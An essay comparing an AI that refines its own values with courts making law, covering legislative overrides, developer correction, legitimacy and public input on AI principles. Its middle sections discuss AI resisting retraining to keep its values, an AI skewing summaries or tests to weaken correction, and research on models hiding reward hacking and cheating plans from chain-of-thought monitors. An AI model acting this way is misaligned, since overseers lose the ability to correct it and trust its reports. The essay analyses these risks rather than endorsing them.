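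All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed to know whether the judge was right. There is no known answer to check against when the question is whether a therapist's rule should favour confidentiality or safety. A debate on that question can still bring out considerations the judge had overlooked, which is much of what the lawyers did for California's court, but it can't show whether the judge was right to find one side more persuasive.

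A debater's stake in the outcome resembles a lawyer's fee, since it gains by winning and loses nothing if the rule is bad. That incentive makes lawyers useful, but a lawyer also has a client, who knows things the lawyer doesn't and can refuse to let the matter drop. In a debate between models, no one fills the client's role, and someone else has already chosen the question. The problem is worse when the question concerns the AI's own values. In the experiments by Kenton and by Carro, both debaters were the same model. If they are debating whether that model should have more freedom to revise itself, both sides may lean the same way, and Kant's accuser would lose before the judge heard anything. Rewards for winning are meant to overcome this. In the mathematics experiments they did improve accuracy, even when the researchers had instructed the model to misbehave, because a good objection pointed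 to an error that the judge could often recognise.

Courts appoint guardians to act in lawsuits for people who can't speak for themselves, such as young children, and let outsiders, such as the psychiatric associations, file briefs. A developer could similarly give a women's refuge and a patients' association the right to submit cases to the support system, see how it decides them, and receive a reasoned answer to their objections. The refuge would know women whom nobody warned, and the patients' association would know people who had stopped confiding in anyone. Both would want to keep arguing after the developer lost interest. But they would also become repeat players, with favourite cases and a position to defend, and people whom neither represents would still have nobody to bring their cases.

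## Who can overrule the AI, as a legislature can overrule a court?

A women's refuge that submits a case to the support system may get a reasoned answer and still think the rule is wrong. The losing side in a state's highest court may also disagree with the rule, but it can ask the legislature to change it, as California's therapists did when they wanted the duty to warn narrowed.

### Checks on courts from outside

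How easily outsiders can undo a ruling depends on what the court was interpreting. If it was a statute or the common law, the legislature can override the ruling with a new statute. If the US Supreme Court was interpreting the Constitution, an ordinary statute usually can't override it, and an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The legal scholar Richard Hasen, in SCOTUSblog's *Scholarship highlight*, describes the amendment route as "nearly insurmountable".

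Americans have amended the Constitution a few times to reverse the Supreme Court, and *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) mentions several of these amendments. The Thirteenth and Fourteenth reversed *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which had denied that Black Americans could be citizens, but only after a civil war. The Sixteenth, which allowed a federal income tax, came eighteen years after the ruling it reversed. The Twenty-Sixth gave eighteen-year-olds the vote in state elections less than a year after the Court ruled that Congress could not do so by statute.

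In 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment itself grants citizenship by birth, and President Trump asked Congress to end birthright citizenship by statute. According to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026), the Speaker of the House thought this would take another amendment. Congress has more options after some other constitutional rulings, because it can rewrite a law that the Court has struck down. Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, found that Congress later restored, at least in part, 29.3 per cent of the federal acts that the Court struck down while William Rehnquist was chief justice.

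Politicians also choose the judges. This check works slowly, since a president can fill a seat on the Supreme Court only when a justice dies or leaves, but it can reverse rulings that legislation can't. Opponents of *Roe v. Wade* spent decades proposing amendments without success, and the Court overruled *Roe* soon after one president had appointed three new justices.

Finally, courts need other people to carry out their judgments. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* (1788) that the judiciary was the weakest branch because it commands neither soldiers nor money. When the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock school in 1957, a federal court's desegregation order took full effect only after President Eisenhower sent in the army. The support system similarly depends on others when it alerts the police, who can decide not to act.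 But an AI agent with access to a company's computers carries out its own decisions, so nobody has the chance to refuse.

### Why case law can get stuck

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that law that grows out of custom and precedent sometimes needs correction by legislation, though he thought it usually serves people better than designed law. Barry (1982) treats this argument as Hayek's concession that society is not completely self-correcting.

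Hayek's reason is that judges are supposed to protect the expectations that earlier decisions created. If a line of cases has taken a wrong turn, each new decision that follows it gives more people a reason to rely on it. A judge who sees the mistake can't simply reverse it, because the new rule would apply to people who acted under the old one. Case law therefore tends to move in one direction, and a court can reach a point where it can't sensibly continue or fairly turn back. A legislature can announce a new rule in advance and apply it only to the future.

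He thought the most common cause was that the people who developed the law came from one class and mistook that class's views for justice. He had in mind the law between masters and servants, landlords and tenants, and creditors and debtors. One example is the fellow-servant rule. From the 1830s, English and then American judges held that workers hurt by a colleague's carelessness could not sue their employer, on the theory that they had accepted that risk with the job. Judges added exceptions over the following decades but kept the rule. Legislatures removed most of its effects by passing workers' compensation laws, first in Britain in 1897 and then across the American states in the 1910s.

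Courts do overrule themselves, and some limit a new rule to future cases, so Hayek's claim is too strong if it means that judges can never reverse a rule. But he only needs the weaker claim that a reversal is more disruptive when it comes from a court than from a legislature. The usual practice in the United States supports this, since a judicial overruling normally applies to disputes already under way and a statute normally does not.

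An AI with a file of precedents could get stuck for the same reason. Suppose the support system has promised users for a year that it will keep certain confidences. If it then decides that the promise was a mistake, it can't alert anyone about past conversations without betraying users who relied on that promise. Somebody outside the system can announce a new rule to users and apply it from a certain date. Hayek's point about class also applies, because the people who write to the developer, pay for the product and rate its answers are users, and the rules will probably come to suit them better than the people they talk about.

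### How often Congress overrides the Supreme Court

Until the 1990s, law professors assumed that Congress rarely bothered to correct the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. In 1991 William Eskridge searched congressional committee reports and found that Congress had overridden 121 of the Court's statutory decisions between 1967 and 1990. Frost writes in *Academic highlight* that this surprised almost everyone. Eskridge and Matthew Christiansen later extended the count to 2011 and found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. They counted a statute as an override if it rejected the Court's holding, would have changed the result of the case, or would have changed later cases.

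Scholars disagree about when Congress began to override fewer Supreme Court decisions. *End of the Dialogue?* (Hasen 2013) found that Congress overrode an average of 12 decisions per two-year term from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000 and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. Christiansen and Eskridge found that overrides peaked in the 1990s, with 86 decisions overridden between 1991 and 1999, or more than twenty per term, and fell sharply after 1998. The findings differ mostly because the studies used different methods. Hasen relied on committee reports, as the 1991 study had, but by the 1990s these reports discussed court decisions much less. Christiansen and Eskridge also looked up every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 in Westlaw, a legal database that marks decisions superseded by later statutes.

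Hasen blames political polarisation for the decline in congressional overrides. He argues that bipartisan overrides have become rare and that partisan ones need a single party in near-total control of Congress and the presidency. Christiansen and Eskridge reply that Congress was more polarised in the 1990s than in the 1980s but overrode more decisions. They suspected that President Clinton's impeachment had exhausted the House Judiciary Committee, which handles many of these bills, but they found little support for this in the committee's output after 1998.

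Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover in the long run. Their test was *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), in which the Supreme Court narrowed protection against harassment at work and Justice Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to respond. If Congress did not do so within the decade, they wrote, that would suggest a lasting decline. Roll Call reported in July 2026 that Congress had last passed a law in direct response to a Supreme Court ruling in 2009. That report probably misses some less prominent overrides, since Christiansen and Eskridge count one from 2010, but a response to *Vance* would have drawn attention. Hasen's more pessimistic view has held up better so far.

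### Somebody has to notice

The 2009 law began when an anonymous note told Lilly Ledbetter, who had worked for nearly two decades at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama, that men in the same job earned more. In 2007 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that she had complained too late, because the deadline ran from the original decisions about her pay. Ginsburg's dissent invited Congress to correct the ruling. Democrats then won the presidency and large majorities in Congress, and the new statute restarted the deadline with every unequal pay cheque. The correction therefore depended on the note and probably also on the election.

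Such public rebukes are a minority of overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge found that most overrides are routine updates that both parties support, often passed years or decades after the decision. Federal agencies took a noticeable part in 70 per cent of the overrides, and in three-quarters of those Congress adopted the agency's view. Agencies have lawyers who read every relevant ruling and contacts among the staff who draft bills. Women and racial minorities did better in Congress than in the Court, which surprised the two scholars, but very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor. A 1996 statute made it even harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions, overriding fourteen decisions, most of which had already made such challenges hard.

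After a legislature overrides a court, judges still have to notice the change. *Communication Breakdown* (2020), by the legal scholars Deborah Widiss and Brian Broughman, compares how often courts cited Supreme Court decisions that the Court had overruled, decisions that Congress had overridden, and similar decisions that nobody had rejected. They subtracted the citations that criticised a decision or warned that it was out of date from its other citations. This net figure fell quickly after an overruling. After an override, it followed almost the same slow decline as for decisions nobody had rejected, even ten years later.

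Citation counts can't show that any particular citation was a mistake, because an override may leave part of a decision standing. But the gap in citations between overruled and overridden decisions remained when Widiss and Broughman compared overrulings and overrides that rejected the old decision to a similar degree. Part of the cause is that legal databases rely on judges to report that a decision has lost its force, so they take more than four years on average to flag an overridden one. In mid-2014 Westlaw still hadn't flagged a Supreme Court ruling about tobacco that Congress had overridden in 2009.

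The Court is especially reluctant to overrule its own readings of statutes, reasoning that Congress can correct them. That was reasonable while Congress overrode a dozen or more decisions each term. If Congress has mostly stopped, the errors the Court leaves to it will usually go uncorrected.

Developers could fall into the same arrangement. They might have an AI follow its recorded decisions even when it doubts them, because they can always step in. They might also assume that the AI will find most of its own mistakes as it keeps refining its rules.

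### Overruling an AI today

For now, a developer can override its AI far more easily than Congress can override the Court. The developer can retrain the model, rewrite its principles, or decline to release it, all without a Senate vote. Anthropic and OpenAI also ask their models to accept this. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine its overseers' ability to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems. Claude may object and, as a "conscientious objector", may refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists "self-preservation" and "evading shutdown" among the goals a model must not pursue for their own sake.

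These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but models don't always comply. Suppose internal tests show, shortly before a planned release, that a model does not reliably stay within what people have authorised it to do. If its written principles already included this rule, they were not enough to make the model comply, but the developer can still shelve the release.

The developer can overrule a change in the model's values only if it has tested for that change and still controls the model. Doing so resembles the Senate rejecting a nominee more than Congress overriding a judgment. A company loses most of this power if it publishes a model's weights, since anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version. It is fairly easy to check whether a model stays within its permissions, but much harder to detect a gradual change in how much weight it gives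 to the women its users talk about. No company is publicly known to test for this before a release.

An AI may also keep applying an old rule after its developers override it, as courts can after a legislature overrides them. Suppose the developers of the support system rewrite its principles so that it must alert someone whenever a user threatens an identifiable person. The system's file still holds thousands of decisions made under the old principle, with no note of the change. A copy that searches the file for a similar case will find one of these decisions and may follow it. Developers can prevent this by deleting or marking the old decisions, which a court system with millions of published opinions can't easily do. But someone has to work out which decisions depended on the old principle, and some will have relied on it without citing it.

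### An AI that wants to keep its values

Judges who resent a statute that undoes their work can read it very narrowly or strike it down as unconstitutional, but they can't stop the legislature from passing it. An AI could have a reason to prevent a correction and some means of doing so. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would share a few intermediate ones, including keeping their goals as they are. If the support system cares only about confidentiality, a future in which it cares about something else is worse by its present standards, because it will keep fewer confidences. It can reach this conclusion without fearing change or being attached to itself.

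In experiments, models have resisted retraining that would have changed their values. The experiments used artificial situations, and nobody knows how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Conservatism about its values may protect an AI from extreme goals, and it is Ngo's main reason for doubting that an AI would end up with a trivial one. But an AI that resists its own clever arguments for dropping honesty may also resist its developers when they find that its idea of honesty is mistaken. It would have to resist changes that start in its own reasoning while accepting changes from people entitled to make them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to specify an agent that would accept correction in this way, and found that the obvious fixes failed. If the agent loses by being shut down, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If its designers compensate it too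 generously, it has a reason to cause the shutdown. If they compensate it exactly, it has no reason to keep the off switch working.

An AI can also influence its reviewers in ways that judges can't influence Congress. It may write the summaries they read, draft the tests they use, or grade the examples used to train its successor. It could weaken an override without refusing anything if, for example, its summary left out a case that would have alarmed them.

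### Speed and scale

Hayek worried that judges change the law too slowly, but an AI may change its rules too quickly for anybody to check them. Suppose the support system holds a million conversations a day, and one in two thousand raises a question that its file does not answer, so the system records a new decision. That makes 500 new precedents a day. If the developer's staff can read 50 a day, they will have 13,500 unread decisions after thirty days. If one decision in a hundred is mistaken, the system makes ten mistakes every two days, and reviewers who choose decisions at random will find about one of them, while later decisions build on the other nine.

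Reviewers could start with the decisions that the most conversations rely on, or with those on which copies of the system disagreed, rather than choosing at random. Christiansen and Eskridge propose something similar for Congress. If six justices certified that a question about a statute needed attention, and the relevant committees of both houses reported a bill, Congress would have to vote on it without the delays that usually kill such bills. The support system could certify its own doubtful cases in the same way, though this would miss every mistake it was confident about.

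Developers could instead hold back each new decision until a person approves it. That closes the gap, but the system can then learn only as fast as its reviewers read, and it still has to answer the man threatening his wife in the meantime. A possible solution is a temporary decision that settles the current conversation but becomes a precedent only if somebody confirms it.

All copies of the AI apply a mistaken rule at the same time. By contrast, when California's court laid down a duty that Texas thought unwise, Texans were unaffected. Suppose the support system has a million conversations a day and a new rule fails in one of every ten thousand. The rule then fails a hundred people a day, or a thousand in total if the developers take ten days to notice. They could first try the rule on one per cent of conversations, which would cut the failures to one a day. But one failure a day is easier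 to overlook than a hundred, so the trial might have to run for months.

A correction to an AI model or its principles can reach every copy within hours, while courts may go on citing a decision for a decade after the legislature has overridden it. But a developer's correction can also be wrong, and it spreads just as quickly. A company that tests its model's new rules on a small scale has the same reason to test its own corrections that way.

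### When the AI thinks the override is wrong

Suppose the support system has adopted a rule of alerting someone whenever a user makes any threat, and its developers want to switch the rule off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed choices like this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that an AI which is unsure of its own judgment has a reason to let people stop it. Say the system thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rule does good worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it does harm worth 20. Switching the rule off is worth 0. If the system keeps the rule whatever the developers say, it expects

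0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Developers who always knew whether the rule was good would stop it only when it was harmful, so deferring to them would be worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. Real developers make mistakes. If they judge wrongly a fraction *e* of the time in either direction, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*,

which is more than 4 as long as they are wrong less than a third of the time. The system should then give way even though it believes its rule is probably right.

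The result changes if the AI is more confident. At 95 per cent confidence, keeping the rule is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only if the developers are wrong less than about one time in ten. An AI that reasons like this will defer least when it is most certain, and a persuasive but faulty argument for a new value would make it certain. This is the strongest reason to want an AI that accepts correction without first calculating whether the correction is worth it. Anthropic's constitution takes this view, treating the priority on accepting oversight as insurance against mistakes in training. It acknowledges that Claude will sometimes have to give way when resisting would have been right.

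An AI that always defers will be no better than whoever controls it, and courts show how much harm such deference can do. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, opposed slavery, but in 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, whom federal officers were holding under the Fugitive Slave Act that Congress had passed the year before. The officers sent Sims back to Georgia. Robert Cover's *Justice Accused* (1975) studies judges like Shaw, who enforced laws they thought evil because they believed their office required it.

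At present, the private company that controls an AI can overrule it. Members of Congress vote in public and voters can remove them, but a company can change an AI's principles overnight without telling anyone, for reasons unrelated to whether they were right. If alerts drive subscribers away, the developer of the support system has a motive to overrule a good rule about threats, and the women it protected will never know it existed. Hayek's complaint about law made by one class would then apply to the company's correction as well as to the rule.

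Anthropic's constitution says that the company's authority comes from current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for Claude, and not from any special wisdom. An AI that picked another overseer because it disliked the one it had would be taking a dangerous amount of power for itself. That seems right as an argument against letting the AI choose, but it doesn't make the company answerable to anyone. Legislatures and courts can do so by making the developer liable to the people its system fails or by requiring it to publish changes to the system's principles. Congress's recent record gives little reason to expect this soon.

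Much of the disagreement depends on what deference requires. A judge who can't accept a statute may dissent, explain why in public, or resign, and the statute still takes effect. The support system could refuse to help with a task it thinks wrong, and record its objection, without deceiving its developers or hiding a copy of itself. This standard would have let Shaw step aside, though it would not have freed Sims. It also protects an AI less than it protects a judge. When Congress overrides a judge's ruling, she still holds the view that led to it, but retraining can remove the AI's objection along with its rule, and the new version may sincerely agree that the old one was mistaken.

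Developers can limit that loss by keeping the earlier version and its recorded objections. In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and to interviewing each one before retiring it. But a company can leave objections to its own decisions unread, so an outside body, such as a court or a regulator, would need the right to see them.

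## Does an AI's revised set of values need public acceptance?

A regulator might conclude that the support system's new rules were better than its old ones. A user could still ask who gave the system the right to apply the new rules when it told the police something they had said in confidence. People ask the same question about courts, and lawyers usually treat it as a question of legitimacy.

### Three senses of legitimacy

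Lawyers use "legitimate" in three senses, which Fallon separated in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005). A ruling is legally legitimate if it meets the law's own criteria, for instance if the court had power to hear the case. It is sociologically legitimate if people believe it deserves their respect. It is morally legitimate if it does deserve respect, and normally obedience, even from people who think it mistaken. Something can be legitimate in one sense but not another. *Author's Response* (Fallon, 2020) gives the example of the Nazi regime, which may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in Germany in the 1930s but had no moral legitimacy.

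The authority claim is that values refined the way courts refine law deserve the deference that court decisions get. This is a claim about moral legitimacy, so neither a survey showing that users trust an AI nor a contract letting the developer change the AI's principles would establish it. Fallon names three sources of moral legitimacy, democratic decision, just results and fair procedure. He also stresses that a ruling can be legitimate without being correct, since nobody can expect a court to get every case right.

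### Why people obey rulings they dislike

Much of the evidence on sociological legitimacy comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler (not the Tyler who studied holdings). For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, explains that Tyler interviewed the same people twice because a researcher can't ethically arrange for the police to treat people badly, but can see how people's views change after an encounter. To study these encounters, Tyler used only people with a personal stake in one, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

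He found that people obeyed the law mainly because of their own morals and because they thought the authorities were entitled to obedience, and much less because obeying served their interests. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether the police and courts had used fair procedures. People judged fairness by whether they could state their side, whether officials seemed neutral and honest, and whether officials treated them with respect. Whether they won mattered less. *Obeying the Law in America* reports that nearly all Americans accept a duty to follow even laws they consider mistaken.

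Tyler's study is limited because it relied on people's reports of their own obedience. Hamilton warns that his most complex analyses used the smallest samples and that other causal explanations might fit the same data. She also doubts that the findings hold everywhere, because revolutionary leaders talk mostly about unfair shares and seldom about unfair procedures. When citizens are short of potatoes, she writes, letting them speak freely about potatoes may no longer give the authorities more time. Later surveys in many countries have generally linked fair procedure to legitimacy and legitimacy to obedience. In studies that follow people over time, fair procedure seems to increase obedience only by making the authorities seem more legitimate.

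Tyler told an interviewer for UVA Law that his model only describes what people say affects them and is not normative. This matters for an AI because the support system can let each user talk for as long as they like and never sound impatient or contemptuous. If Tyler is right, users will then accept its decisions more readily, including its bad ones. A developer who trains the system on users' ratings will tend to improve its manner whether or not its decisions improve. The woman a user threatens has no chance to speak to the system.

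Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide legitimacy into a felt obligation to obey and a feeling of trust. Someone may trust an AI's advice about his temper without feeling obliged to follow it, so high trust in surveys does not show that people accept the AI's authority.

### Why law that many people enforce has to be public

Tyler's respondents lived under police and courts that could punish them. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked what law would have to be like if ordinary people had to do the punishing instead, as in medieval Iceland or gold-rush California.

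In their model, one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cut costs in a way that one buyer regards as cheating. Each buyer judges by her own standards, which the other cannot see. Only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to deter him. Each buyer must therefore sometimes give up a good purchase to punish a wrong done to the other, even though she doesn't care about her.

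She may join the boycott anyway, because refusing would show that she no longer supports the arrangement, and the arrangement would collapse. Suppose she loses 10 by joining, and the seller's fear of boycotts is worth 3 a month to her. Joining is worthwhile if she expects the arrangement to last at least four more months. If the shared rules cover only half of what she counts as cheating, the arrangement is worth 1.5 a month and has to last at least seven months. If the rules may change next month in ways she can't foresee, she has little reason to join.

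Hadfield and Weingast conclude that an institution can sustain such a boycott only if its rules have the qualities people associate with law. The rules must be public, stable and general enough for each buyer to work out how they would apply to a future case. They must give one answer and cover wrongs to both buyers. Hadfield and Weingast also expect a lasting institution to let a buyer explain how her circumstances fit the rules.

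Hadfield and Weingast's result protects only the people whose help is needed. If a third buyer's boycott makes no difference, the rules in their model can ignore her. The pressure also depends on shared enforcement, and they leave open whether a system that relied entirely on central punishment would have the same qualities. An AI that can freeze an account enforces its rules alone, so they would work just as well if they were secret and changed every day. The support system, by contrast, needs police officers to act on its alerts, and they will stop if they can't see any pattern in them. The alerts work without the help of the woman a user threatens, so her position is closer to the third buyer's.

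### Good values and the right to apply them

A court that refines a rule also imposes it, so the comparison between courts and AI conflates whether the refined values are good with whether the court or AI may apply them to other people. David Estlund separated these questions in *Democratic Authority* (2008) with a reply to an expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

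When an AI revises only its private ideals, almost the only question is whether the new ideals are good. It might decide that it has been too quick to take credit, or that it should check its work more carefully than anyone asks. People don't need public approval to try to become more patient, and there is no obvious reason why an AI should. But its developers still need to know what the ideals are, because some that look private affect other people. An AI's decision to be more loyal to its present values, for example, would affect everyone who may later need to correct it.

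An AI that advises millions of people can influence them but not command them. Suppose two million people a year ask it whether to leave their partners and, on reflection, it starts giving more weight to family duty. If this changes the answer in one case out of fifty, 40,000 people a year get different advice. They are free to ignore it, as readers can ignore a newspaper columnist. But a columnist's readers usually know her opinions, while the AI's users can't allow for a change they haven't heard about. The developer should therefore announce the change and make sure people can get advice elsewhere, but it doesn't need their agreement first.

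An AI that decides about other people's money or liberty needs legal authority as well as good values. Suppose an AI that handles disability payments concludes, after careful thought, that the money should go to those in greatest need, although the legislature has tied payments to past contributions. Many philosophers would agree. But if the AI acts on its conclusion, it takes money from people to whom the law promised it, and they can't choose another payments office. Its authority comes from the statute, so it can recommend the change but has no right to make it. The support system's advice about a user's anger needs only an honest notice, but its alerts may lead the police to detain him, so the rule about alerts needs the backing of the law.

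Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) challenges this separation. Raz held that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. If an AI were reliable enough, good judgment alone would then give it authority. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and how a society distributes its money is plausibly one. People would also need evidence that the AI is reliable, and its own confidence is not evidence of that. Still, the two questions are partly connected. Fallon holds that people should reject a theory of judging that leads to severe injustice, however fairly judges apply it.

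### What a published opinion does

Courts rely on their written reasons to justify their power. Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always broader than the decision it supports, and he returned to the subject in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. If a judge convicts a cyclist in a park because bicycles are fast, she commits herself to convicting a fast skateboarder too, unless she can explain why skateboards are different. People who don't want such a commitment avoid giving reasons. Juries normally give none, and the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it refuses to hear a case.

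A judge who explains a ruling loses some freedom in later cases and lets outsiders criticise her reasons. Psychiatric associations could challenge the 1974 *Tarasoff* ruling effectively because the court had said why it thought therapists should warn potential victims. Stevens (2020) argues in *Setting precedents without making norms?* that judges should state their reasons but sometimes serve the common law better by not setting a precise general rule. An AI could likewise record why it sent an alert without making every decision a rule for all its copies.

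An opinion can also hide the real reason for a decision. In 1942 German saboteurs landed in the United States, and the government wanted to try them before a military commission and execute them quickly. At least one was an American citizen with a serious argument that he was entitled to a trial in an ordinary court. President Roosevelt apparently let the justices know that he would ignore a ruling against him. In *Ex parte Quirin*, the Supreme Court rejected the prisoners' claims almost immediately after the hearing and promised an opinion later. Six of the men were dead by the time the opinion appeared, and Fallon thinks it failed to explain away an earlier case that favoured the citizen.

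Fallon assumes for the sake of argument that a conscientious justice in *Quirin* would have sided with the citizen, and that the Court ruled otherwise to protect its standing with the public. He concludes that, on these assumptions, the case was wrongly decided, because the Court could not have admitted its real reason without losing the respect it was trying to keep. He does not object to justices considering public respect when they choose a general approach to their work. An AI that wants its decisions to be acceptable can use Fallon's reasoning as a test. If it softens a rule because users dislike the rule, it should be able to tell them so.

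### Can a model's written reasoning serve as an opinion?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer could publish this text with each important decision, but it may only justify a choice the model had already made, much as the Supreme Court issued its full opinion in *Quirin* months after announcing its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1's about 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models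 in six settings where a flaw let them earn a high score without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again in a separate conversation with the order reversed. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini did so on 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04 per cent. A reader who saw only one of the two answers would have had no reason to doubt it, which is a good argument for publishing many decisions together.

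A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. In a 2025 paper, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks too hard to solve without written reasoning, and found that the models then had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) adds that models are much worse at following instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, than instructions about their final answers. The omissions in Chen's experiments are therefore probably not deliberate concealment. But choosing between confidentiality and safety may not require much reasoning. A model can lean one way immediately and then write an argument for it, as people do.

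A model's reasoning may not stay as readable as it has been. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Developers can also make reasoning harder to monitor through training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. A company that publishes its model's reasoning has a motive to train the model to write reasoning that looks good to the public.

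Developers could avoid this by keeping two documents. One is the AI's raw reasoning, which reviewers read but nobody uses in training. The other is an opinion written for the public, which commits the AI to a reason. People don't expect a judge's opinion to record how she reached her decision, and it serves much of its purpose even when it doesn't.

Testers can also check an AI's opinion by rerunning the case with details changed, which nobody can do with a judge. Suppose the support system reports that it alerted the police because a user had named a date and a weapon. Testers can remove the weapon from the conversation, run it again a thousand times, and see whether the alerts stop. If the alerts continue, but become rarer when the user writes like an educated man, the stated reason was not the real one. This method needs no access to the model's thoughts, but testers will find only the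 influences they think of changing.

### Asking the public to write the principles

Anthropic trains its models partly by having them compare possible answers against a written list of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes the company's principles as a public reference point that people can criticise.

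Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went further and asked the public to write the list. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had at least heard of generative AI. Participants could vote on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave and then add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

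To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, estimated what share of each group agreed with each statement, and multiplied the two shares. A statement with the support of 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

and would just have missed the cut-off, which was 0.723. One with 98 per cent and 50 per cent scores 0.49, though it might have an overall majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still amounts to majority rule. Multiplying the shares does protect the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority too small to form a group of its own, such as people with a rare disability.

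Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and one with Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, and the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to opinion questions matched those of Americans less well, by two or three points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. So people who write principles for an AI may not want it to share their views.

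The researchers made many choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the public's list would have as many ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed statements that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. A similar process for the support system would have to keep those statements, because that system can alert the police, and whether it should is the central question. The researchers did not ask anyone how to resolve conflicts between principles, and left that to the model. Precedents settle such conflicts, and a self-refining AI would do most of its revising on them.

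It is also unclear how closely models follow such lists. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows a given principle. In its own tests, trained models did well on principles about what to avoid and worse on principles about what to do. More than half of the principles in the public's list were about what to do.

Later experiments have reached more countries but provide less evidence about effects on models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Participants largely agreed with OpenAI's principles, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. In a follow-up, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and wrote their own. Unlike Huang's participants, they could not see or vote on what others had written, so nobody could learn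 whether a new criterion had wider support. Teams that OpenAI paid to develop such methods found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next, and struggled to reach people without good internet access.

### Consultation and consent

Critics object that a company does not obtain people's consent by asking for their views. Consent requires being able to refuse, and in these projects the company or its partners chose the participants, removed statements and decided what to do with the result. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* gathered the views of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans on making AI safe. OpenAI agreed to join a discussion and to consider and respond to the findings, but it did not promise to follow them. A thousand Americans also cannot consent for other people, such as a user in Brazil or a woman whom a user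 threatens.

The usual reply is that nobody consents to courts either. California's therapists never agreed to a duty to protect strangers. David Hume made the same point about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), comparing citizens to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If legitimacy required everyone's consent, hardly any court or government would be legitimate. None of Fallon's three sources of legitimacy requires everyone's consent, though a serious consultation could contribute to fair procedure.

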